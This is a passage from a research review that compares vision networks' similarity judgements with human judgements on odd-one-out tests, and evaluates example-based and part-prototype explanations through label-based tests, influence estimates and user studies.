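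Günther and colleagues suggest that the cause is the usual way of scoring classifiers, which treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Networks may therefore learn to weight small details more than overall form. They call this speculation, and the experiment with fewer classes only partly supports it.

### Coarse groups, fine differences and class boundaries

The Levels dataset separates kinds of comparison that the other tests mix or leave out. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* describes its odd-one-out choices, which 473 people made on ImageNet photographs. A coarse triplet has images from three different categories, a fine triplet has three images from the same category, and a class-boundary triplet has two images from one category and one from another. To keep ImageNet's many dog breeds and birds from dominating, the researchers sampled evenly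 from 717 broader groups. They told participants they could go by either meaning or appearance.

Labels can't determine the answer to a coarse or fine triplet, because all three labels differ or all three match. People still agree about many of these triplets, based on similarities that the labels leave out. Five people answered each triplet, and each person's choice matched the majority of the other four 61.92% of the time for coarse triplets and 65.92% for fine ones, nearly twice the rate that random choices would give. For class-boundary triplets, the rate was 89.21%, and people answered faster, in about 2.0 seconds compared with 3.1 for fine and 3.3 for coarse triplets.

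The table shows how often seven networks made the same choice as people, before any retraining on human judgements. ViT stands for vision transformer, a common network design that comes in small (S), base (B) and large (L) sizes. The other four networks are all base size.

| Network | What it learned from | THINGS | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 39.3% | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
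| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 34.8% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet images without labels | 46.8% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | A larger set of images without labels | 51.2% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| CapPa | Writing captions for images | 40.6% | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP | Matching images with text | 43.2% | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
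| Human agreement | | 67.2% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

On average, the networks fall about 17 points short of human agreement on coarse triplets, 14 on fine ones and 3 at class boundaries, where some networks exceed the human figure. They can do so because the researchers compared networks with the majority choice, which is less erratic than one person's choices. The human figures for Levels are therefore a useful reference but not an upper limit on network scores.

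Training on labels rewards a network for telling one class from another, which is the same ability a class-boundary triplet tests. The loss doesn't require dogs to be closer to fish than to furniture, so a network can classify well even if the way it arranges classes makes little sense to people. In the ViT-B trained on labels, for example, photographs of lizards were close to photographs of some plants and fruits because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. A person sorting the same photographs would usually put the lizards with other animals.

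Comparing ViT-B with DINOv1 shows how much the training task may matter. Both have the same design and size and learned from ImageNet photographs, but only ViT-B learned from the labels. They score about the same at class boundaries, while DINOv1 is 16 points ahead on coarse triplets and 17 points ahead on fine ones. This suggests that networks trained on ImageNet labels inherit the labels' insensitivity to everything except class membership. DINOv1's 90.1% at class boundaries also shows that a network can learn to match people there without labels, presumably because images of one class often look alike.

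The choice of layer may exaggerate the difference. The researchers took the label-trained networks' embeddings from the layer before the output. Muttenthaler and colleagues had found in 2022 that the output layer consistently matches THINGS choices better for networks trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so ViT-B might do better than 34.9% on THINGS if measured there. The difference remains with a different formula for closeness. When the researchers used correlations between embeddings instead of dot products on the set of 118 photographs that 20 people had arranged on a screen, ViT-B's similarities had a rank correlation of 0.056 with people's, against 0.312 for DINOv1.

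The agreement of around 90% at class boundaries comes mostly from easy triplets, such as two deer and a fire engine. The researchers drew the third image at random from the other groups, so it will seldom look much like the query image. High agreement on these triplets doesn't show that networks and people would agree on a hard one, such as the query deer, the snow deer and the empty forest.

A network that matches human judgement should also be uncertain about the triplets people find hard. People took longer over triplets on which they disagreed, so the researchers used response times as a sign of uncertainty and correlated them with how evenly each network's three similarities were spread. The correlations ranged from 0.208 to 0.432 at class boundaries. On coarse triplets they ranged from −0.014 to 0.184, so a narrow margin in a network's similarities was a poor guide to whether people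 found the choice difficult.

*Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the Levels data, reported that networks trained on images and text match people better than other networks do on coarse groupings. But in the later figures, DINOv2, which was trained without text, leads on coarse triplets. In both versions, networks match people best at class boundaries and worst on coarse groupings, so that pattern is the safer finding.

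### Does higher accuracy still come at a cost?

For classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the newer figures are consistent with the older ones. ViT-L is much larger than ViT-S and does better at class boundaries, but it matches people less often on THINGS, coarse triplets and fine triplets. Making such a network larger helps with the class distinctions in its labels but does not bring it closer to people on the other three tests.

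The pattern doesn't extend to all networks. SigLIP's larger version, So400m, was trained on the same collection of images and text as the smaller one and scores higher on all four tests: 44.2% on THINGS, 50.2% on coarse triplets, 57.3% on fine ones and 90.4% at class boundaries. The improvement on THINGS is only one point, so greater size does no harm here but doesn't solve the problem. DINOv2's results are mixed, about five points above its predecessor's on coarse triplets and about five below on fine ones.

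The newest models in these comparisons are Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both images and text. On Levels, they roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better networks in the table. Training on vast amounts of language had therefore not removed the gap by 2025. These results don't show how well the versions Google has released since then match people.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the trade-off. Among networks trained to classify ImageNet, more accurate ones agree with people no better on objects and slightly less on distorted patches. For networks trained in other ways, agreement depends more on the training task and data than on accuracy. The falling scores on distorted patches come from ImageNet classifiers from 2022 and earlier, so they may not describe current models.

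### What each test measures

Studies seem to conflict partly because they use different tests. People judge THINGS triplets mostly by meaning and BAPPS patches by appearance, so a network can succeed on one for reasons unrelated to the other.

AlexNet ranks very differently on BAPPS and THINGS. On BAPPS, it outscores every standard modern network that Kumar and colleagues tested. When Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped the THINGS triplets by the concept people seemed to use, such as animals or vehicles, AlexNet was among the worst networks for almost every concept, even after the researchers adjusted its embeddings to fit human answers. EfficientNets did poorly on both tests, so one ranking is not simply the reverse of the other.

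The relation between accuracy and agreement with people also differs between the two tests. It is nearly absent on THINGS but strongly negative on BAPPS beyond the peak. Neither result is enough to conclude that more accurate classifiers generally agree less with people, or that accuracy makes no difference.

Levels and the 3,000 rated pairs fall between these extremes, because their photographs differ in both content and look. The networks in the table rank in the same order on THINGS and on coarse triplets, which suggests that the two tests measure much the same thing. The order changes on fine triplets, with DINOv1 first and DINOv2 second. All the images in a fine triplet show the same kind of thing, so people have to rely on something else, such as pose, colour or setting.

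A model can score well on any one of these measures without agreeing with people in general. A researcher who chooses AlexNet for its BAPPS score gets a model that matches human judgments of blur and noise reasonably well but often groups objects differently from people.

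## Is a same-class image the right answer for an example-based explanation?

To score an example-based explanation, researchers must decide which training image the method should have presented for the query. The easiest rule accepts any image from the same class. This fits how people read such explanations, roughly as "this is a deer because it resembles these other deer". But under this rule, a method can receive a perfect score for images that users consider poor matches.

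### The identical class and subclass tests

Hanawa and colleagues turned the rule into a formal test. Let x be the query and ŷ the class that the model predicts for it. A relevance measure R scores every training image x′, together with its label y′, against the query. The method presents the pair with the highest score:

(x̄, ȳ) = the training pair (x′, y′) that maximizes R((x, ŷ), (x′, y′))

The method passes the identical class test on this query if ȳ = ŷ. Its overall score is the share of queries on which it passes.

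The test uses the predicted class, even when the prediction is wrong. If a classifier mistakes an empty forest for a deer, the method must present a training image labelled "deer" to pass. The method fails if it presents another empty forest, even though that image would be a better clue that the classifier is wrong.

Hanawa and colleagues consider passing the test a minimal requirement, so a measure that passes may still give poor explanations. They require it because "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" sounds illogical. They expect users who see such an explanation to assume the model is wrong, even when its prediction is right, and eventually to ignore the model. They cite a 2015 finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Their own tests had no participants, so they did not check whether users react this way.

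The identical class test is easy to pass when classes are broad. If a model only separates animals from vehicles, an image of a frog passes as an explanation for an image of a cat. The identical subclass test therefore requires the image to come from the same finer category as the query. To run it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers randomly merged the classes into two and trained a model to tell these apart. For each query the model classified correctly, they then checked whether the presented image had the same original class.

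Some users would accept the frog, since frogs and cats both have eyes. Hanawa and colleagues reply that we can't expect all users to group animals in the same way, so only an image from the same subclass will satisfy everyone. They merged the classes at random so that no measure could benefit from fitting a particular set of categories. They confirmed in a preliminary check that the models still distinguished the original classes. The subclass test is stricter than the class test, but it also relies on labels, and a cat in an unrelated pose and setting would pass it.

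### Which relevance measures passed?

Some of the measures compare pixels or embeddings, and others compare gradients. An image's gradient lists how the network's loss on that image would change with a small change in each learned parameter, so training on images with similar gradients changes the parameters in similar ways. One gradient-based measure, the influence function, estimates how much higher the loss on the query would be if the network had trained without a given image.

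The researchers used six datasets of images, text and tabular data, and repeated each test ten times with 500 queries. The table gives average success rates for some of the measures. Its last column gives the result of the random-weights check for faithfulness.

| Relevance measure | Identical class | Identical subclass | Random-weights check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of pixels | 66.9% | 62.1% | Failed |
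| Cosine of last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% | Passed |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% | Failed |
| Dot product of last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% | Failed |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% | Passed |
| Dot product of gradients | 70.1% | 40.3% | Passed |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% | Passed |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. The pixel comparison beat the influence function on both label-based tests, although it does not use the model. That ranking is reasonable if the aim is to find a plausible example, but it is little evidence of which training images affected the model.

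The near-perfect class score of the gradient cosine follows partly from its formula. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that it splits into two factors:

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

The first factor compares the two inputs' residuals, r and r′, and the second compares the inputs themselves. A residual is the list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the image's label. The query's residual uses the predicted class instead of the label.

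The deer photographs show the effect. Suppose a linear classifier works on their embeddings. As before, the cosine similarity is 0.71 between the query and the empty forest, and 0.62 between the query and the snow deer. These similarities and the probabilities below are invented.

| Photograph | Probability of deer, forest, truck | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Query, predicted "deer" | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |
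| Snow deer, label "deer" | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | −0.30, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Empty forest, label "forest" | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.20, −0.30, 0.10 |

The residuals of the query and the snow deer have a cosine of 0.89, so the gradient cosine is 0.89 × 0.62, or about 0.55. For the empty forest, the residual cosine is −0.84 and the gradient cosine is about −0.60. The embeddings alone would rank the forest first, but the gradient cosine ranks the snow deer first because it is calculated partly from the labels. This gives it a built-in advantage on a test that uses those labels as the right answer.

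This advantage doesn't explain the subclass result. With only two classes, the residual factor is 1 for every training image from the predicted class and −1 for every other image, so it can't rank images within a class. When Hanawa and colleagues used this factor alone, it scored about the same as random guessing on the subclass test. The 75.3% must therefore depend on other information in the gradients.

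### Class outliers

Dot products did badly because they grow with the length of a gradient or embedding. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A typical deer photograph has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient, while an odd photograph of a truck has a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.1. The dot products are 1.8 and 5, so the truck ranks higher. Hanawa and colleagues found that the influence function and the gradient dot product kept selecting a few images with very long gradients, whatever the class of the query.

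Images with long gradients are usually ones the model classifies wrongly or without confidence, often because they are abnormal in some way (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). Class outliers (training images unlike the rest of their class) are likely examples. A toy deer among photographs of live ones could appear influential for every query and so reveal little about any particular prediction.

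Dividing by the length of the gradient removes most of this effect. But Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that gradient length matters a lot in training, even if current estimates often give it too much weight. An outlier could therefore have really influenced the model. When a method returns an outlier from the wrong class, the identical class test can't distinguish a bad estimate from a correct finding about an unusual image.

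### Ten queries and two methods

A small invented example shows how the choice of right answer can reverse a ranking. Method A searches only the class the model predicted. Method B searches all the training images for the one that looks most like the query. Each method presents one image for each of ten queries, and participants say whether it looks similar to the query.

| Number of queries | Method A's image | Method B's image |
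|---|---|---|
| 4 | Predicted class, looks similar | Predicted class, looks similar |
| 5 | Predicted class, looks different | Other class, looks similar |
| 1 | Predicted class, looks different | Other class, looks different |

On the same-class test, A scores 10 out of 10 and B scores 4. By the participants' judgments, A scores 4 and B scores 9. If an image must pass both tests, each method scores 4. The ranking reverses because of the five queries in the middle row, which are like the deer in the woods, where Method A shows a deer in the snow and Method B shows an empty forest.

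The scores also depend on the details of each test. If two of the model's ten predictions were wrong, scoring against the queries' true labels would reduce A's score from 10 to 8. If the participants were asked whether the images showed the same kind of thing, their answers would agree more with the labels.

### Similarity and influence are different claims

A retrieved image may look like the query, have a similar embedding, or have influenced the prediction. Any of these can be true without the others, so researchers need to know which one a method is meant to show before choosing a test.

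Testing whether images look alike requires human judgments. For instance, people could choose whether the retrieved image or another training image looks more like the image being explained. The results should be scored against the limit set by how often people agree with each other.

For embeddings, the test is a calculation that uses a chosen layer and formula, and the random-weights check can expose a poor choice of either. If the closest image looks like a strange match, it may reveal something about the model rather than a fault in the explanation method.

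Influence concerns what happened in training. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, start from the most direct test, which is to remove a training image, retrain the model and measure the change:

influence = loss on the query without the image − loss on the query with it

If removing the snow deer lowers the query's probability of "deer" from 0.90 to 0.88, the loss rises from about 0.105 to 0.128, so the snow deer's influence is about 0.022.

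An image can look very similar to the query and have almost no influence. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs that closely resemble the query, removing one changes little because the model still learns from the other. A similar image can also have negative influence, which makes it evidence against the prediction. A photograph of an empty forest, labelled "forest", may teach a model to associate trees with that class, which makes "deer" less likely for the query. If so, removing the photograph would lower the loss on the query.

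Retraining for every image takes too much computation, so researchers use estimates such as the influence function. Zhu and Cangelosi note that in deep networks these estimates can differ from the results of actual retraining, partly because training outcomes vary with the random starting point. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that most predictions depend moderately on many training images. Removing a group of images may therefore be a better test than removing one.

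Many papers on influence skip such tests and show a query next to the training images that their method ranked highest. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this practice unscientific. Readers have no right answer to compare the images with, and they rarely know the dataset well enough to notice what the method missed. They may also see the pattern they expect. This objection applies to informal inspection. It doesn't rule out controlled experiments on whether images look alike, but even a well-run one can't show that an image influenced a prediction.

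### Do nearest neighbours help people check a classifier?

Another way to evaluate examples is to see whether they help people with a task. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed each of 320 lay participants a series of photographs with the classifier's predicted class and confidence, and asked whether each prediction was right. One experiment used ImageNet and the other used Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds. The classifier was ResNet-34, which gets 73.3% of ImageNet images right.

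One group in each experiment saw only the prediction and the confidence score. The others also saw one type of explanation. Two groups saw heatmaps, one made by GradCAM, which uses gradients, and the other by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the prediction. Another group saw a map of the most prominent object, made without using the classifier. The last group saw the query's three nearest neighbours, measured by distance in the last convolutional layer.

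The search for neighbours covered only the predicted class, so every neighbour would pass the identical class test. Before each question, all participants also saw a definition of that class and three random training images from it. Any advantage for the neighbour group therefore probably came from seeing images close to the query.

For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 images that the classifier got right, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 that they had altered slightly to make it fail. Each participant answered 30 test questions, plus 10 easy ones to check their attention. The table shows average accuracy.

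| What participants saw besides the prediction | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neighbours were significantly better than GradCAM and the prominent-object map. The neighbours often exposed an error because real members of the predicted class looked unlike the query. For example, when the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. In a smaller study of 11 researchers, accuracy was also higher with neighbours (76.7%) than with GradCAM (68.0%), but each group had only five or six people.

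People judged predictions on dog images significantly less accurately when they saw neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than when they saw only the confidence score. Two breeds can look so similar that the nearest images from the wrong breed seem to confirm the prediction. On unaltered dog photographs, people accepted 73.4% of predictions when they saw neighbours, compared with 66.7% when they saw only confidence scores. With neighbours, they accepted more of the correct predictions (79.6% against 75.1%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (33.0% against 41.7%).

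Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The researchers also reweighted their results for unaltered images to match the usual mix of easy and difficult cases, in which most predictions are right. For dogs, people shown neighbours then reached 82.9%. An automatic rule that accepted every answer above the best confidence cut-off reached 81.1%, and every other group of people did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, the automatic rule reached 80.8% and people shown confidence scores reached 84.8%. Neighbours and the best heatmap each added about four more points.

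### Debatable labels and heatmap scores

Labels also determined which of the participants' answers counted as correct. Neighbours did best on easy and hard ImageNet images but not on medium ones, so Nguyen and colleagues looked at the medium images that people shown neighbours had misjudged. About 63% of these images had debatable labels. One showed a prominent spider, and its neighbours were very similar spider images, but its ImageNet label was "spider web", so accepting "spider" counted as an error. Another clearly showed the same thing as its first neighbour but had a different label.

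Other failures involved classes that really do look alike. The neighbours didn't help people tell a Cardigan corgi from a Pembroke, or a palace from a monastery. In those cases the label may well be right, and the close resemblance misleads the user. Counting both kinds of failure together mixes users' mistakes with problems in the dataset.

The researchers also checked whether three standard heatmap scores predict how much a heatmap helps people. These scores compare a heatmap with a box drawn around the labelled object. One is based on whether the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the box, and the other two measure the overlap between the highlighted area and the box. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the scores' correlations with people's accuracy were only 0.15 to 0.22. In the other three combinations of heatmap method and dataset, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

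The weak correlations give researchers reason to doubt that a higher box score means a more useful heatmap, but they don't prove that good localization is useless. Only about two people judged each image with each heatmap, so the accuracy for a single image was very uncertain, which tends to push correlations towards zero. The comparison also covered only images that the classifier got right.

### Neighbours from other classes

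If neighbours from one class can make a wrong answer convincing, neighbours from competing classes might reveal the mistake. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *PCNN* (2023) with photographs of 200 bird species. One group of 33 people saw five neighbours from the predicted species. Another group of 27 saw one neighbour from each of the classifier's five most probable species, so four of their five images would fail the identical class test.

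People who saw several species were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for those who saw only the predicted one. They caught more of the classifier's errors (49.3% versus 22.3%), but they also accepted fewer of its correct answers (79.8% versus 91.0%).

The researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which favours explanations that make people suspicious. The classifier is normally right 88.6% of the time. If people judged right and wrong predictions as accurately as they did in the study, those with same-species neighbours would be right about 83% of the time at that rate (0.886 × 91.0 + 0.114 × 22.3). Those with mixed neighbours would be right about 76% of the time, so the ranking would reverse. The two types of explanation would lead to equal accuracy if the classifier were right about 71% of the time. Mixed neighbours are the better choice below that rate,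 or when missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

This result doesn't directly contradict Hanawa and colleagues, because their tests apply to images offered as reasons for a prediction, and neighbours from other species serve as alternatives to compare the prediction with. But a researcher who used the identical class test to rate explanations meant for finding errors would give a lower score to the type that revealed more than twice as many errors.

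### Effects on people's own judgement

Neighbours can also change how people see the query. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, showed 149 people photographs of baseball and other sports. For each photograph, participants said whether it was about baseball and predicted how a classifier would label it, then saw the classifier's label. After the first 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, which the researchers had arranged to often come from the other class.

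By the last block, people shown neighbours predicted the classifier correctly on 14.3 of 20 photographs, compared with 12.8 for people who weren't. This is a real improvement, but the score is not impressive, because always predicting that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. The neighbours helped most when their classes matched the classifier's answer, and tended to mislead people when they didn't.

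Meanwhile, participants who saw the neighbours became worse at recognising baseball. They labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly before the neighbours appeared, then 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two blocks. The group without neighbours stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of people with neighbours gave the right class, compared with 99% of those without. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the photographs more as the classifier did. Participants may also have confused the two questions on the screen, or taken the neighbours as hints about the right answer.

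Nearest neighbours had a different effect on judgement in experiments with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Ford and Keane (2022) summarise these earlier studies, by Kenny and colleagues, in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. Some participants saw a network's answers with nearest neighbours, and others saw only the answers. People who saw neighbours still recognised the wrong answers as wrong, but rated them as less wrong. The neighbours had no such effect on ratings of right answers.

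The softer ratings could be reasonable. If a network reads a badly written 4 as a 9, seeing similar 9s may help a person understand how the mistake happened. But seeing them could also make people too tolerant of a system that often fails. Ratings alone are not enough to tell understanding from excessive tolerance, or to establish whether the neighbours played any part in the network's answer.

Ford and Keane then gave 96 English speakers both ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script that they were unlikely to know. Participants took longer with the Kannada digits and found it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Everyone saw three neighbours with each answer, so the study shows the effect of familiarity but can't show whether the neighbours helped. Readers of ordinary digits know that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2. Without that kind of knowledge,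 a person can see that two Kannada symbols look alike but can't tell whether the small difference between them makes them different numbers.

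## Do the prototypes a model calls similar look similar to people?

Part-prototype networks store patches of training images as prototypes and classify a new image by how closely its patches match them. The matches shown in an explanation are therefore part of the calculation, whereas researchers usually look up nearest neighbours after the network has given its answer, so the neighbours may have nothing to do with it. But the network measures closeness between embeddings, and two patches with close embeddings may look quite different to people.

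### From patches to a class

ProtoPNet, from 2019, was the first of these networks, and most later ones build on it. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, trained a version on CUB, a dataset of almost 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. It stores ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, and classifies a photograph in four steps:

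1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers, which serve as the embedding of one patch.
2. Each prototype is also a list of 128 numbers. The network calculates the squared distance from the prototype to all 49 cells and keeps the smallest, d.
3. It converts d into a similarity, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
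4. For each species, it multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the answer.

Suppose a network distinguishes only two species and stores a head prototype and a wing prototype for each. The distances below are invented, and ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | Smallest distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Head of species A | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Wing of species A | 1.0 | 0.69 |
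| Head of species B | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Wing of species B | 0.5 | 1.10 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, species A scores 3.09 and species B scores 1.32. The network predicts species A, and the explanation shows the bird's head next to the stored head as the strongest reason.

Class labels influence which patches count as similar. During training, ProtoPNet pulls each prototype towards patches from its own class and pushes it away from patches of other classes. It then replaces the prototype with the nearest real training patch from its class, so that the prototype can be shown as an image. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Chipping Sparrow and the Field Sparrow, whose wings look almost the same. A prototype of the Chipping Sparrow's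 wing has to match that wing but not the Field Sparrow's, although most people would call both a match.

The picture in the explanation can also mislead. The program finds the matching patch by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photograph. Huang and colleagues note that deep layers do not reliably preserve position, so a cell may contain information from elsewhere in the image. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), Nauta and Seifert therefore treat the calculation as faithful by design but want researchers to test the pictures separately.

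### Do the matches land on the same body part?

CUB's annotators marked the positions of 15 body parts, such as the back, breast, eye and leg. Huang and colleagues use these marks to check whether a prototype keeps matching the same part. For every test photograph of the prototype's species, they place a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the best match and record which parts fall inside it. Let a₁ be the share of photographs in which the first part is in the box, a₂ the share for the second part, and so on. A prototype is consistent if

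max(a₁, a₂, …, a₁₅) ≥ 0.8

and the network's consistency score is

consistency score = consistent prototypes / all prototypes

If the box contains the eye in 27 of 30 photographs, the largest share is at least 0.9 and the prototype passes. It fails if the box contains no single part in more than 15 of them, because the largest share is then at most 0.5.

Huang and colleagues built ProtoPNet on five image networks, and its consistency score ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%. Most of its prototypes therefore did not stay on one body part, even within a single species. The researchers' improved version scored between 56.5% and 72.0%.

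Purity, a related measure, is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching image patches that show the same annotated part. Nauta and Seifert report a purity of up to 93% on CUB for PIP-Net, a newer part-prototype network. That figure can't be compared directly with a consistency score, because purity covers only the ten best matches, while consistency covers every test photograph of the species and gives no credit below 80%. Purity also depends heavily on the underlying image network. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) cites a purity of 0.92 for PIP-Net with one image network and 0.63 with another.

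Part labels can conflict with human similarity judgements just as class labels do. Suppose a prototype's ten best patches all show heads, five plain red and five with black and white stripes. Its purity is 100%, but many people would say it mixes two things. Another prototype's patches all show the same dotted plumage, four times on the breast, three on the wing and three on the back. Its purity is only 40%, but people may see at once what the patches have in common.

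Something like the second case occurred in the network that Nauta and colleagues trained, where a prototype from the Spotted Catbird closely matched a patch of a differently coloured bird from another species. A person might have expected the match to depend on green, but it depended mainly on the dotted pattern. Nauta and Seifert accept that part annotations miss prototypes of this kind, which stand for a colour, texture or shape instead of a body part. They still consider the annotations valuable, because checking against them is much cheaper than running studies with people.

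The size of the box is also a problem for the consistency score, because one box can contain several parts. A prototype may count as consistent because the eye is always in the box, even if the network is responding to something beside the eye.

### What people think of the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested two part-prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on CUB. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the photograph contains the prototype, until it arrives at a species. The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each study. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the patch it had matched, and the researchers compared these ratings with the networks' similarity scores.

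For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, so its scores barely predicted how similar people would find a match. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, with p-values of 0.49 and 0.12. Agreement with people would seem to give a negative correlation here, because Kim and colleagues take the lack of a significant negative correlation as a sign of a gap. The p-values fit a sample of only about ten data points, so even −0.52 could be due to chance. The studies found no significant relation for ProtoPNet, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

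People also struggled to use the matches. In one task, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the species' names, and had to choose the correct one. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. In another task, they saw one prediction at a time and accepted 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 62.8% of ProtoTree's. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so the tree format was probably not the obstacle.

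Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for relying on a rating scale, which people may use in different ways, and for hiding the networks' similarity scores from participants. They also criticise it for marking each match with a rectangle, which can include parts of the bird that the network barely responded to. In their own study, they outlined only the area with the strongest response. They showed participants two matches at a time and asked which had similar regions. Participants could also answer "both" or "none".

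The study covered six part-prototype networks and three datasets, one of birds, one of cars, and one of cats and dogs. Participants judged 1,984 pairs. TesNet did best, but people judged only 43.0% of its matches to be close. It is a successor of ProtoPNet that forces the prototypes of a class to differ from one another. ProtoPNet came second with 40.4%.

Participants were much more positive about the prototypes on their own. They judged that 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes showed a relevant, identifying part of the object. A prototype can therefore be easy to understand even if the network matches it to patches that people find unlike it. Readers of a paper that prints only its prototypes would not see this mismatch.

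The table lists these results beside Huang and colleagues' consistency scores for the same types of network. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and ProtoPool shares prototypes among classes.

| Network | Consistent prototypes | Prototypes people approved | Matches people judged close |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 53.3% | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 60.3% | 35.0% |
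| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 89.6% | 35.0% |

TesNet ranks first in every column, but the order of the other networks differs between columns. ProtoPool's consistency score, which is based on part annotations, is more than twice ProtoPNet's, but people judged fewer of ProtoPool's matches to be close.

The comparison is rough. The consistency scores come only from CUB, and the two teams used different image networks, although the order in the first column is the same for all five that Huang and colleagues tried. Consistency also measures a prototype's behaviour across many photographs, whereas the participants judged single matches. Participants made only a few hundred judgements for each network, so differences of a few points in the last column may be due to chance.

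The 43% also depends on how hard the test was. Davoodi and colleagues included ACE, a method that finds groups of similar patches without classifying anything, and people judged 30.6% of its pairs to be close. ACE's developers had used an easier test, in which people see several patches from one group and pick out an intruder from elsewhere. Nauta and Seifert report that people found the intruder 97% to 99% of the time. They suggest making the test harder by choosing an intruder that the network also scores as slightly similar.

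People can predict a network's answer without finding its matches convincing. In another experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, participants saw ten matches for an image, each with the network's relative confidence and a number for the prototype's class. They guessed which class the network had chosen and were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.9% for TesNet, but they may have counted the class numbers without looking at the patches. The experiment also used only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision.

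### Matches that depend on invisible changes

Even a match that looks right to people may depend on something they can't see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They ran two experiments, each challenging one half of this condition.

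In the first, they took a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as head to head. They searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In their examples, the altered photograph looks the same to a person and ProtoPNet still classifies it correctly, but the head prototype now matches the stomach.

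The researchers tried to move each of the five strongest matches in 200 photographs and succeeded with at least one in 99.5% of photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. Including such altered images in training reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

Nobody would encounter these alterations by accident, but the second experiment is closer to ordinary use. JPEG compression makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces, and images from different sources are often compressed by different amounts. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of CUB's 200 species at random, heavily compressed all images of those species, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture of compressed and uncompressed images. When they removed the compression from a test photograph, its similarity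 to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions of the photograph look much alike.

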